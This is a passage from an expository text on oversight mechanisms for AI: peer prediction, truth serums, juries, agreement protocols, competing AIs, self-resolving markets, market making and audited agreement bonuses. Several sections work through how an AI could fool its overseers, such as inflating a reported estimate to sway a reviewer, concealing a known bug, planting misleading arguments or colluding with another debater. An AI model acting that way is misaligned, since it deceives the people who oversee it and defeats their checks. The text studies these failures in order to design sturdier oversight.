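Liu and colleagues paid each participant an extra $0.50 for naming the real culprit. They could do this because they knew who it was, whereas the ministry doesn't know whether the heart study is sound. If the ministry paid judges a flat fee, they would earn the same for a careless verdict as for a careful one. Peer prediction would reward careful work, but its simplest form requires the ministry to know how judges' verdicts are related.

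Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets this information from the judges. Each judge gives a verdict and also predicts what share of the judges will give each verdict. A judge who chose answer $k$ receives

$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}}_{\text{information score}} + \;\alpha\,\underbrace{\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of judges who gave answer $j$, $\bar{y}_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is this judge's own prediction. The ministry chooses the weight $\alpha$. The information score is positive for answers that are more common than the judges predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

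Suppose 40% of a large group of judges call the heart study flawed, and every judge had predicted 25%:

| Verdict | Share who gave it | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 40% | 25% | ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 |
| Sound | 60% | 75% | ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 |

Everyone's prediction score is 0.40 ln(0.25/0.40) + 0.60 ln(0.75/0.60), or about −0.05. The minority who found a flaw therefore earn more than the majority, which could never happen if judges were paid simply for agreement.

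Honest judges expect higher scores because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the earlier example, where half of all studies are sound and each judge is right 80% of the time, a judge who has found a flaw expects 68% of the others to find one too, while a judge who hasn't expects only 32% to find one. Each judge therefore expects the rest of the group to underestimate how common that judge's verdict is. If everyone else is honest, a judge who finds a flaw can expect an information score of 0.13 for reporting it and −0.43 for hiding it. A judge who guesses without reading the study averages −0.15.

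The weight $\alpha$ also affects whether judges score higher by being honest than by all giving the same answer regardless of the study. If all the judges call every study sound and predict that everyone will do so, they all score zero. With $\alpha = 1$, the judges' scores always add up to zero, so honest judges also average zero. A smaller weight gives honest judges a positive average because it reduces the penalty for imperfect predictions without changing the information score.

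### Trusting the verdict that surprises people

The same two questions can improve the group's verdict as well as its payments. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted, even if it isn't the most popular.

Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because they know it is a large historic city in that state. The people who say no usually know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many others will get this wrong. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average predicted share of "yes" answers is therefore higher than the actual share, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't correct the majority here, because both groups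 are about equally confident.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer mistakes than majority voting. On the 290 questions where they also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer mistakes than confidence-weighted voting. The improvement was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge.

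People know that expensive artworks are rare, so they tend to give a low price to any work they don't recognise. Each person may be right to do this, but a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 artwork above $30,000, while the majority did so only 10% of the time. Similarly, if the judges on a jury all know that most published studies are sound, their vote could hide real evidence of a flaw.

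Prelec and colleagues' rule is guaranteed to pick the answer that best fits the available evidence, but that answer may be false if the evidence is misleading. The guarantee also depends on people reasoning well about what others will say. A mistaken minority could win if it correctly expects to be outnumbered while the majority expects almost everyone to agree.

### Making the payment work for three judges

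The Bayesian truth serum needs a large group, but a ministry might have only three or five judges per debate. One difficulty is that in a small group, a judge's own vote noticeably changes how popular an answer appears. Suppose there are five judges, and one of the first four (25%) calls the study flawed. If the fifth judge also calls it flawed, the share rises to 40%. If everyone had predicted 25%, the fifth judge would receive an information score of 0.47 solely because of their own vote.

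*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) found the same effect when using Prelec's score to train a language model on groups of 64 responses. The paper notes that the effect shrinks in proportion as the group grows, and that Prelec's formula for small groups avoids it by leaving out the two people being compared.

But that formula can fail too. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people in which an honest report earns −0.45 on average and a false one earns 0.30. Witkowski and Parkes therefore designed another payment, first published in 2012, that works for any group of three or more.

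Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge the heart study. To set Ana's pay, the ministry starts with Ben's prediction of the percentage of judges who will find a flaw. It raises the prediction if Ana reports a flaw and lowers it if she doesn't. The size of the change is the distance from Ben's prediction to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, so a prediction of 32% becomes 64% or 0%. The ministry then scores the adjusted prediction as a forecast of Carla's report, using one minus the Brier score.

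Ana gains by being honest because Ben didn't know what she found. If she found a flaw, she believes his prediction is too low and wants the ministry to raise it. With judges who are right 80% of the time, an honest report then earns her 0.75 on average, compared with 0.61 for a false one. The ministry separately scores Ana's prediction against Carla's report, so she has a reason to predict honestly too.

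This version works only for yes-or-no questions. It also assumes that the judges start with the same beliefs about how often studies are flawed and how reliable judges are, but a statistician and a cardiologist may start with different ones.

### Tests of these payments on people

The best evidence that the Bayesian truth serum works on people comes from surveys. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) used questions for which they knew roughly how a group of honest people would answer, but not each person's honest answer. Paying people according to the truth serum made the answers more honest.

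Results from surveys about what people would pay for goods are less consistent. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes one study in which the method corrected people's answers for only one of the goods tested. In another, by Weaver and Prelec, the method did better than having people swear an oath to tell the truth.

In many applications, nobody can tell whether the method helped. *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* asked PhD candidates about gift authorship, the practice of listing someone who didn't contribute as an author. About 31% admitted to it. The researchers used what the candidates expected of their colleagues to estimate the true figure at 46%, but they had no independent count to compare it with.

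*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways to pay for answers that nobody can check, and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend them yet, mainly because they are so complicated. If judges don't understand how their answers affect their pay, the incentive can't influence them as the theory predicts. Telling judges that honest answers earn the most might be enough, but only if they believe it.

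Organisers sometimes simplify the payment in ways that weaken the incentive to answer honestly. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) describes an experiment that gave a $5 bonus to the 10% of participants with the highest scores. In such a contest, a judge with a modest chance of a high score might prefer a risky answer to an honest one, because finishing in the middle pays no more than finishing last.

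A simpler option is to pay judges for predicting the verdict of a better panel. Lehmann describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people. Some learned that they would earn most by predicting what a team of superforecasters would say, and this group made significantly more accurate forecasts than people without that incentive. The ministry could pay ordinary judges for predicting the verdict of a small expert panel with more time. The method is only as reliable as the experts, because a judge who expects them to be wrong earns more by repeating their mistake.

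### When every judge reads the same transcript

The theory behind the Bayesian truth serum assumes that judges' impressions are related only through the truth. Under this assumption, if the heart study is flawed, one judge's chance of noticing the flaw doesn't depend on whether another judge noticed it. This is plausible when judges examine different parts of a study by themselves, but it fails when they all read the same debate, because a persuasive speech can mislead them all.

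Suppose one debater sounds more convincing in each transcript, regardless of who is right. Nine in ten judges can tell which debater sounded better. A judge who checks the evidence instead can pick the correct debater 80% of the time. The table gives a judge's average information score for each way of voting, assuming the other judges predict each other's votes as well as they can.

| How this judge votes | Others vote on the evidence | Others vote on who sounded better, in the same transcript | Others vote on who sounded better, each in a different transcript |
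|---|---|---|---|
| On the evidence | 0.13 | −0.25 | 0 |
| On who sounded better | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

If the other judges vote on the evidence, a judge does best by doing the same, so honesty remains an equilibrium. But if everyone reads the same transcript, voting for the better speaker is also an equilibrium, and it takes less effort. A judge who checks the evidence while everyone else votes for the better speaker is still right 80% of the time, but loses money because their verdict matches the majority's only half the time.

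Peer prediction has the same problem when students grade essays by length. The problem is worse in a debate because the debaters write the transcript and training rewards them for winning votes, so they have an incentive to create whatever impression the judges will agree on.

If a misleading speech convinces judges, they will vote honestly for the wrong side, and the Bayesian truth serum will reward them for it. The payment gives judges a reason to report their beliefs, which the debaters can influence.

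The "surprisingly popular" rule could help if some judges see through a speech and know that others won't. Suppose a speech wrongly persuades 70% of judges, who expect 85% of the panel to agree with them. The other 30% correctly predict that 70% will be persuaded. The average prediction is 0.70 × 85% + 0.30 × 70% = 80.5%. Only 70% vote that way, so the minority's verdict is more popular than predicted, and the rule correctly selects it. The judges who noticed the slant in Liu and colleagues' experiment might have been such a minority, but the researchers didn't ask them to predict other people's verdicts. The rule would also favour a minority who wrongly believed they had seen through an honest speech.

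### Keeping judges' impressions separate

One remedy is to collect reports before the debate, when the debaters can't yet have influenced any of the judges. Each judge could spend an hour with the heart study and submit a sealed verdict and prediction, which the ministry would score against the other judges' early reports.

Witkowski and Parkes also designed a version for this situation, which works with as few as two people, even if they start with different beliefs. It questions people both before and after they see the evidence. The ministry could ask Ana how likely another judge is to find a flaw before she opens the study, and again after she has read it. If her estimate rises, reading the study presumably made her more suspicious of it. The method can't work for opinions that people already hold when they arrive.

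Early reports leave out whatever the debate would have revealed. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges were right only 41.3% of the time before their debates. Paying judges for agreement among such reports could reward shared misconceptions, so early reports are better for checking how a debate changed judges' minds than for replacing the final verdict. But a debate that moves every judge in the same direction may have either misled them or exposed a real flaw.

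Alternatively, the ministry could run the debate several times and give each judge a different transcript. If chance determines who sounds better in each one, judges who vote for whoever sounds better will agree only half the time. Their average information score falls to zero, while judges who all check the evidence still average 0.13 (last column of the table). The ministry could also swap the speaking order between transcripts, so that any advantage from speaking first doesn't always help the same side.

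Separate transcripts don't help against a trick that the debaters use every time. If the critic has learned in training that impressive statistical language wins votes, that language will appear in every transcript and the judges will again agree for the wrong reason. False answers that fit what judges already believe will also sound convincing in every debate. The ministry would need judges who aren't all misled by the same things.

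### When a jury helps and when it makes things worse

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that capable debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes replacing the single judge with a jury. Juries help when jurors' mistakes are only weakly related, but combining votes can make the error worse when jurors share a bias.

To calculate the effect on the debaters' incentives, suppose the jurors vote independently and each has the same chance of being right about a particular kind of question. The last column uses the earlier result that a debater who argues for the truth gains the judge's accuracy minus one half.

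| Chance that one juror is right | Five jurors, by majority | Twenty-five jurors, by majority | Gain from arguing for the truth, with 1, 5 and 25 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 0.10, 0.18, 0.35 |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | −0.10, −0.18, −0.35 |

A larger jury makes honesty more rewarding when people tend to get a question right, and makes lying more rewarding by the same amount when they tend to get it wrong.

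The jury's overall accuracy could hide this. Suppose jurors are right 80% of the time on nine questions out of ten and 40% of the time on the rest. Overall, a single juror is right 76% of the time and a jury of 25 is right about 92% of the time, which a developer would probably see as a great improvement. But a debater that recognises the questions on which jurors are usually wrong wins 85% of those debates by lying to the jury, compared with 60% by lying to a single juror.

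The benefit of extra jurors depends on how closely their mistakes are related. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of the share of $K$ judges who are wrong as

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,\bigl[1 + (K-1)\bar{\rho}\bigr]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is each judge's error rate and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Dividing by the variance for a single judge shows that $K$ judges reduce this noise as much as $K/[1 + (K-1)\bar{\rho}]$ independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.3, seven judges are worth 2.5 independent judges, and no number of judges is worth more than 3.3. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two.

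*SLMJury* tested panels of small language models that marked answers as correct or incorrect. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top models made most of the same mistakes. Choosing models with different weaknesses might help, but a designer can measure those weaknesses only on questions with known answers.

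Carro and colleagues found something similar when they built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave the copies different beliefs. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy. In panels of seven, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer during discussion 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected themselves 8.6% of the time.

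In panels of seven that mixed models and personas, those figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The models and personas changed together, so either could explain the improvement.

Requiring panels of three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. For humans, discussion made almost no difference. A ministry would therefore do better to collect sealed votes, at least until someone finds a form of discussion that helps people. It could recruit jurors with different training, such as statisticians, cardiologists and pharmacists. It could also use older studies to measure how often they make the same mistakes, since a panel that looks diverse can still share a bias. For example, statisticians and cardiologists might both trust any study with 40,000 patients.

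### Allowing for mistakes that nobody can locate

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. A jury can average out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that people share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) therefore proposes accepting only arguments that would still hold if a limited number of the human answers were wrong.

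The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human judge's answers to up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument would still hold after the worst possible set of mistakes.

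Suppose Alice's argument for the heart drug is that 66 of 99 papers support it, and suppose people misread at most 10% of the papers. Bob can overrule the judge on nine papers, which leaves Alice with at least 57, still a majority. If people might misread 20%, Bob can overrule the judge on 19, which leaves her with 47, so she loses.

Bob shouldn't be able to decide which answers to reject during the debate, since he could reject whichever ones hurt him. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate starts and asking the copy whether to reject each answer. The ministry can check that the copy stays within the limit by testing it on a random sample of questions. But the copy has to anticipate everything that might come up, which could be very hard in a long debate.

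It is also unclear which questions the limit should cover. Suppose people misjudge 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet about medical studies, and all of these mistakes concern missing records. Debaters trained to win might steer every debate towards missing records, where the judge is always wrong. The error rate on the questions that come up in debates would then be 100%. If the ministry instead applies a 1% limit to ordinary questions, Bob can reject every answer about missing records. That stops Alice from exploiting the mistakes but also defeats any true claim that depends on those records.

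Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on the proposal, generalized this last difficulty. The questions relevant to any one claim may be such a tiny fraction of all possible questions that Bob could replace all of their answers. Dai also asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions have no known answers.

Irving replied that a larger team of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, and that comparing these with ordinary judges' answers would help to estimate the judges' error rate. But Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this rate depends on how debaters present their arguments, so the ministry would have to measure it again as training changes the debaters. Irving also suggested raising $\varepsilon$ until the AI system can no longer do useful work, then lowering it slightly. This gives the strictest workable limit, which may still be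 lower than the judges' actual error rate.

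## Exchanging estimates until the parties agree

A ministry that distrusts its judges could let the reviewer and the AI system settle their disagreement themselves. Each would state a probability that the heart study is sound, hear the other's estimate, and revise its own, repeating this until the two estimates matched.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who share a prior and update by the rules of probability can't "agree to disagree" if their current estimates are common knowledge. Sharing a prior means that they would assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, both know that both know them, and so on. Under these conditions their estimates must be equal, even if they have seen entirely different evidence and never show it to each other.

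### How two estimates converge

Suppose the question is whether a bug affected the heart study. The code went through nine versions, each equally likely to have produced the published result, and only versions 3 and 4 contain the bug. The AI system knows the month of the final run, which narrows the choice to versions 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The reviewer knows which computer it ran on, which narrows the choice to versions 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Both know which versions match each month and each computer. In fact, version 1 produced the result.

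| Speaker | Estimate that the bug affected the study | Basis for the estimate | What the listener can now rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1/3 | One of versions 1–3 has the bug | Versions 7–9, which would have made the estimate 0 |
| Reviewer | 1/2 | Two of versions 1–4 have the bug | Versions 5 and 6, which would have made it 0 |
| AI system | 1/3 | One of versions 1–3 has the bug | Version 4, which would have made it 1 |
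| Reviewer | 1/3 | One of versions 1–3 has the bug | Nothing more |

The AI system gives the same estimate twice, but the second time the reviewer learns that the month did not point to versions 4–6. If it had, the AI system would by then have been certain of the bug.

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson imagines Bob telling Alice that useful quantum computers have a 5% chance of arriving by 2050. Alice hears this and still says 90%. If they share a prior and trust each other's honesty, she should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average, because hers already takes his into account. Human conversations rarely go like this, and Alice might instead expect Bob to move only to 10% or 15%, out of politeness.

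### How many messages it takes

Aaronson initially suspected that reaching agreement might take an absurdly long conversation. He found instead that two people can agree to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of messages of order

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

Ignoring the constant factor, the parties need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 1,000 messages to agree to within 10 percentage points with 90% probability. This limit holds even if each message is only two bits long. It doesn't depend on how much either side knows, so it is the same for a one-page summary as for 40,000 patient records.

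The limit exists because every large disagreement makes the next estimate more accurate on average. Suppose the AI system announces $p$ and the reviewer then revises to $q$, using both $p$ and the reviewer's own evidence. On average, the squared error of $q$ is smaller than that of $p$ by the average of $(p-q)^2$. If the two estimates still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability above $\delta$, the average squared error falls by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. That error is always between 0 and 1, so this can happen at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ times.

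The calculations behind each message are harder. Aaronson designed a version for people with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially with $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which is a billion in the example above. He acknowledges that the procedure isn't practical.

### Agreement without accuracy

Aaronson points out that two people who ignore their evidence and both say 50% agree before exchanging any messages. Careful and honest parties can also agree at 50% without sharing what they know. Suppose the patient file marks treated patients with either a 0 or a 1, and the analysis is sound only if the code expects the same mark. The AI system knows which mark the file uses, and the reviewer knows which mark the code expects. If each mark is equally likely, both say 50% and the exchange ends, although they could settle the question by telling each other which mark they know.

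According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Aaronson's result leaves open when the agreed estimate is approximately correct. Rafael Frongillo and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2021. Their answer applies when the two sides' evidence is "substitutes", meaning that either side's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. Two noisy measurements of the same thing usually qualify, but the two marks are the opposite case because each is worthless alone.

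In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) restate this result with numbers. If the parties agree to within $\zeta$, their estimate is within $10\zeta^{1/3}$ of the one they would reach by pooling everything they know. To guarantee that it is within 0.1 of the pooled estimate, they would have to agree to within one part in a million. Aaronson's limit on the number of messages needed then rises to about ten trillion. Real conversations may need far fewer, but the theorems give a ministry little reason to trust an estimate just because two parties settled on it quickly.

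### Replacing the shared prior with a track record

A reviewer and an AI system have learned from different things and have no shared prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, replaces the assumption of a shared prior with one that people can check. It describes a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can see how each patient reacts to touch. They exchange estimates about one patient after another and learn the true outcome each time.

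Their condition, conversation calibration, requires each side's estimates to match what happens, given the other side's previous estimate. For example, among patients for whom the doctor said 40% and the model then estimated 70%, about 70% should turn out to have the illness. The same must hold for every pair of estimates in every round. People who reason perfectly from a correct shared prior meet this condition automatically, but a simple algorithm can also make any predictive model meet it approximately, whoever its partner is.

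If both sides are calibrated in this way, they agree to within $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of patients in at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, which matches Aaronson's limit. The final estimates are also more accurate than either side's first estimates, and the improvement grows with the length of the conversation.

If the doctor doesn't want to give a number, there is another version in which each side names the treatment it would choose, and they stop when each rates the other's choice nearly as good as its own. This takes at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon)$ rounds, or 100 instead of 1,000 with the earlier figures. The method also extends to larger groups if one member is calibrated with each of the others.

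The ministry could use this method for claims that later trials will confirm or overturn, but not for questions whose answers never become known. The reviewer must also be calibrated, which an algorithm can't ensure.

A capable party can also be calibrated without sharing what it knows. Suppose the AI system knows which 70 of 100 studies are sound. It could open with 70% for every study and then repeat whatever the reviewer says. If the reviewer is calibrated, the AI system is too, and they agree immediately without the reviewer learning which 30 studies are flawed. The accuracy guarantee still holds, because it compares the final estimate with the AI system's stated opening estimate, not with what the system knows.

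Agreement also becomes harder when there are more parties and more things to agree about. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how long it takes AI systems and people to coordinate when they don't share a prior. The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers $N$ agents who must approximately agree on $M$ objectives. Nayebi proves that once either number is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality can remove the burden of communication. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so with 20 objectives there are 900 possible disagreements between two agents. A ministry would do better to seek agreement on the few questions that affect its decision.

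### What a false estimate can do

All of these protocols assume that the parties report their real estimates. Suppose the reviewer and the AI system both begin at 50% and then collect independent evidence about the heart study. The reviewer's evidence lowers the reviewer's estimate to 30%, and the AI system's evidence lowers its own to 20%. If both are honest, they combine the evidence and agree on about 10%:

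$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}\approx 0.11 \quad\text{(odds)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad 10\%$$

If the AI system instead claims 90%, the odds become (0.3/0.7) × (0.9/0.1), or about 3.9, and the reviewer moves to 79%. The AI system can then also say 79%, and the two have "agreed". The reviewer made no mistake in reasoning, but trusted a number based on evidence that only the AI system had seen. A trusting reviewer will move further the more expert the AI system appears.

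### Competition among AIs with different aims

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* drops the assumption of sincerity. A user consults several AIs, each of which wants to influence what the user does. None of them has to share the user's aims, but some weighted mixture of their aims must come close. If $u(a,y)$ is the value to the user of action $a$ when the truth is $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ is its value to the $i$-th AI, the condition is

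$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action and every possible truth. The weights $w_i$ can't be negative and add up to 1, and $c$ is any constant.

The paper's example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose two companies each sell a heart drug, and each company's AI values the patient's health but adds 0.2 points if the doctor prescribes its own drug. The average of their aims is the patient's health plus 0.1 points for either drug. Competition cancels each company's preference for its own drug, so $\varepsilon$ is zero when the doctor chooses between the two. But if the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the companies' shared preference for selling a drug remains, and the average favours either drug over no drug by 0.1 points. The best constant then leaves $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

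In equilibrium, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would have provided, minus $2\varepsilon$. The proof is based on what would happen if one of the AIs switched to behaving like the perfectly aligned one. In equilibrium, no AI would gain by switching, so the weighted average of their aims wouldn't rise either. Since this average is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's aims, the user could gain at most $2\varepsilon$ from the switch. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

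The argument needs the fewest assumptions when the user tests all the AIs and then picks the most useful one. For example, a ministry could try all the providers for a set period and then sign a contract with one. Any AI could then get picked by becoming the ideal adviser. If the user instead consults all the AIs together, the proof also requires that an ideal adviser could teach the user the best action, or at least roughly how good each action is.

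Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable mixtures exist. They had GPT-4.1-mini play an ordinary person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, and made 100 imperfect imitations by rewording its instructions. The best mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single imitation. For films, they used real people's average ratings, and the best mixture reduced the error by 71%. A simple average did worse than the best single model on the films, so the weights matter. Mixtures of nine language models also generally matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single one of them did.

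The researchers fitted these mixtures to existing answers from models that weren't competing. They measured the average error, whereas the basic condition limits the error for every action. In separate simulations of the game, with at most six AIs and nine actions, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second AI usually helped a lot. But the program calculated each AI's best strategy from a small table of values, a far simpler setting than a conversation about a heart study.

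In the model, every AI has the same information, so a much more capable AI that knows more than its rivals could escape this competition. Suppose only one AI knows about the bug on line 2,310, and it wants the ministry to accept the study. Its rivals can't win the contract by offering to reveal a bug they haven't found, so the AI can keep quiet without losing the contract to them. For the competition to work, the user must also understand how each AI behaves and draw the right conclusions from what it says. A ministry that can't tell during the trial period which AI gives better advice may choose the most persuasive one.

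The AIs' errors may also be too similar to average out. If each AI shares the user's aims except for independent random errors, those errors will average out across enough AIs. With ten actions, ten possible truths and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the paper's formula requires about 1,660 AIs for 95% confidence. But developers train models on similar data and with similar methods, so the models' errors are unlikely to be independent. The equilibrium argument also fails if AIs collude, since an AI might then turn down a gain it could have made alone.

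### Using the last forecast in place of the truth

Another approach is to pay for honest estimates during the exchange. In an ordinary prediction market, people profit by moving the price towards what eventually happens. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) replaces the eventual outcome with the last person's forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.

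If the previous forecast was $p$, a forecaster reports $q$, and the last forecast is $r$, the forecaster earns

$$r\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Suppose the market gives the heart study a 50% chance of being sound and the reviewer raises this to 70%. The reviewer earns 0.17 points if the last forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so a group that never uses its evidence can't earn points by agreeing.

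A forecaster who can influence the forecast they are scored against may gain by lying. Suppose the AI system believes 80%, the market is at 50%, and the last forecaster trusts whatever the AI system reports. An honest report earns 0.19 points, but claiming 99% earns 0.64, because two matching forecasts score higher when they are confident than when they are cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore give the last few forecasters a flat fee and score only the earlier ones. Other people's evidence should then outweigh any lie by the time the market closes.

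The number of later forecasters needed depends on how informative everyone's evidence is. If each forecaster is right 80% of the time, the formula requires 21 later forecasters to keep a lie's effect on the expected last forecast below one percentage point. If one party's evidence could be wrong as rarely as once in a thousand times, the number rises only to 46. But the proof fails if others treat the AI system as infallible, because no amount of later evidence would change their minds.

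The later forecasters must also share a prior, and their evidence must be independent given the truth. If they all read the same misleading debate, the AI system earns most by forecasting their shared mistake, as it does in peer prediction. The AI system could also control the last forecast if it ran several of the later forecasters itself.

This market has an advantage over ordinary peer prediction, which doesn't reward a discovery that nobody else could make. In the market, later forecasters can see the AI system's forecast and adopt it, so the system can earn something for knowing about the bug on line 2,310. But those forecasters see only a number, and they adopt it because they assume the system reported it honestly.

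Lehmann sees the scheme more as sequential peer prediction than as a real market, and doubts that markets would work if they paid traders according to their own final price. The organisers of one market on whether published findings would replicate did pay this way, because the replications took too long. The final prices predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results, so this accuracy is no evidence that a market without real results would work.

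### Rewarding an AI for changing a forecast

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, uses the price of a market to predict a human's conclusion. One model, the market maker, forecasts what a person will think about a question after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the trader, writes the argument that will move this forecast the most. The market maker then revises its forecast, and the two repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing. Training rewards the market maker for predicting the person's final view and the trader for how much each argument moves the forecast.

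For example, the market maker might forecast a 70% chance that the reviewer will accept the heart study. The trader points out that the study ignores frailty, and the forecast falls to 25%, which earns the trader 0.45 points. If the trader has a good reply to its own objection, it can earn more by giving that reply next. A well-trained market maker would anticipate these arguments and forecast the final view from the start. The developer then keeps the market maker and discards the trader.

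The trader must care only about the next change in the forecast, a property called myopia. A trader that planned ahead could use a misleading argument to raise the forecast from 70% to 95%, then refute that argument and mention frailty to lower the forecast to 25%. It would earn 0.25 + 0.70 = 0.95 points instead of 0.45. Hubinger hopes that developers could detect planning across steps by inspecting the models, and thinks this would be easier than checking whether a debater plans beyond the current debate.

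A commenter on the proposal objected that market making is harder for the human than debate, because the human has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments rather than just decide which of two arguments is better. Suppose the human can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. Debaters can repeatedly halve the list and follow the half they disagree about, which takes about ten steps. A trader would have to show the human about a thousand additions. The trader could save time by citing the market maker's forecasts for each half, but two wrong forecasts might then support each other.

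*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version with existing language models. The same model played both roles and predicted the right answer to a question instead of a human's conclusion. It could revise its answer up to nine times. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on average for the Qwen models, depending on the set of questions. The GPT models gained 2.7 points on a test of common misconceptions but lost a point on questions about justice.

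These gains are relative to the model's first answer, so some may come from more time to think. Gho and colleagues didn't train the models on the rewards, and they assumed that both roles would act in good faith. A trader trained to move forecasts might behave very differently, especially if it were much more capable than the market maker.

A highly capable trader could also find false arguments that the human finds more convincing than any true reply. The forecast would then settle on a false conclusion about the heart study, even though it correctly predicts what the human will think. Market making therefore depends on every misleading argument having a rebuttal that the human can follow and will believe. Hubinger acknowledges this danger, which debate shares, and suggests letting the trader cross-examine saved copies of itself to expose earlier lies. Exposing a lie would earn the trader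 another reward by moving the forecast back. But if the trader has found a flaw in the human's judgement that no explanation can correct, further questioning won't move the forecast.

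## Combining payments and audits in one design

A designer could bring some of the benefits of exchanging estimates into debate by giving debaters an extra reward when they agree. Kenton and colleagues' critic got almost no reward for confirming a correct solution, so by the end of training it rarely did.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give another reason to want cooperation. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards and must learn them one verdict at a time. They found cases where opposed debaters can't learn the right answers but cooperating ones can, after a limited number of mistakes. However, their cooperating debaters share the aim of making few mistakes, and a ministry that doesn't know the right answers can pay debaters only for agreeing, not for avoiding mistakes.

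### What a bonus for agreement does

In an ordinary debate, the author of the heart study and its critic divide one point between them. Whatever story they agree to tell the judge, one can gain only what the other loses, so they can't both earn more by colluding. (They might still collude if both wanted something besides the reward, such as the ministry's approval of the drug.)

Suppose the ministry also pays each debater a bonus $b$ for agreeing. The pair then earns an extra $2b$ for any common story, true or false. If the story is false, either debater could still expose the lie. By the earlier calculation, that raises its share of the point by $q - 1/2$, where $q$ is the honest side's chance of winning. With equally skilled debaters and $q$ at 69%, the gain is 0.19. If the bonus is 0.2, a debater who exposes the lie loses more than it gains, so the false story becomes an equilibrium.

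Audits can restore the incentive. Let $a$ be the probability that the ministry audits an agreed answer, $d$ the probability that an audit detects a false one, and $L$ the points each debater then loses. Agreeing on a false story stops paying when

$$a \cdot d \cdot L > b$$

With $b = 0.2$ and $L = 1$, the ministry needs these audit rates:

| Chance that an audit detects a false story, $d$ | Share of agreed answers to audit, $a$ |
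|---|---|
| 1 | More than 20% |
| 0.5 | More than 40% |
| 0.25 | More than 80% |
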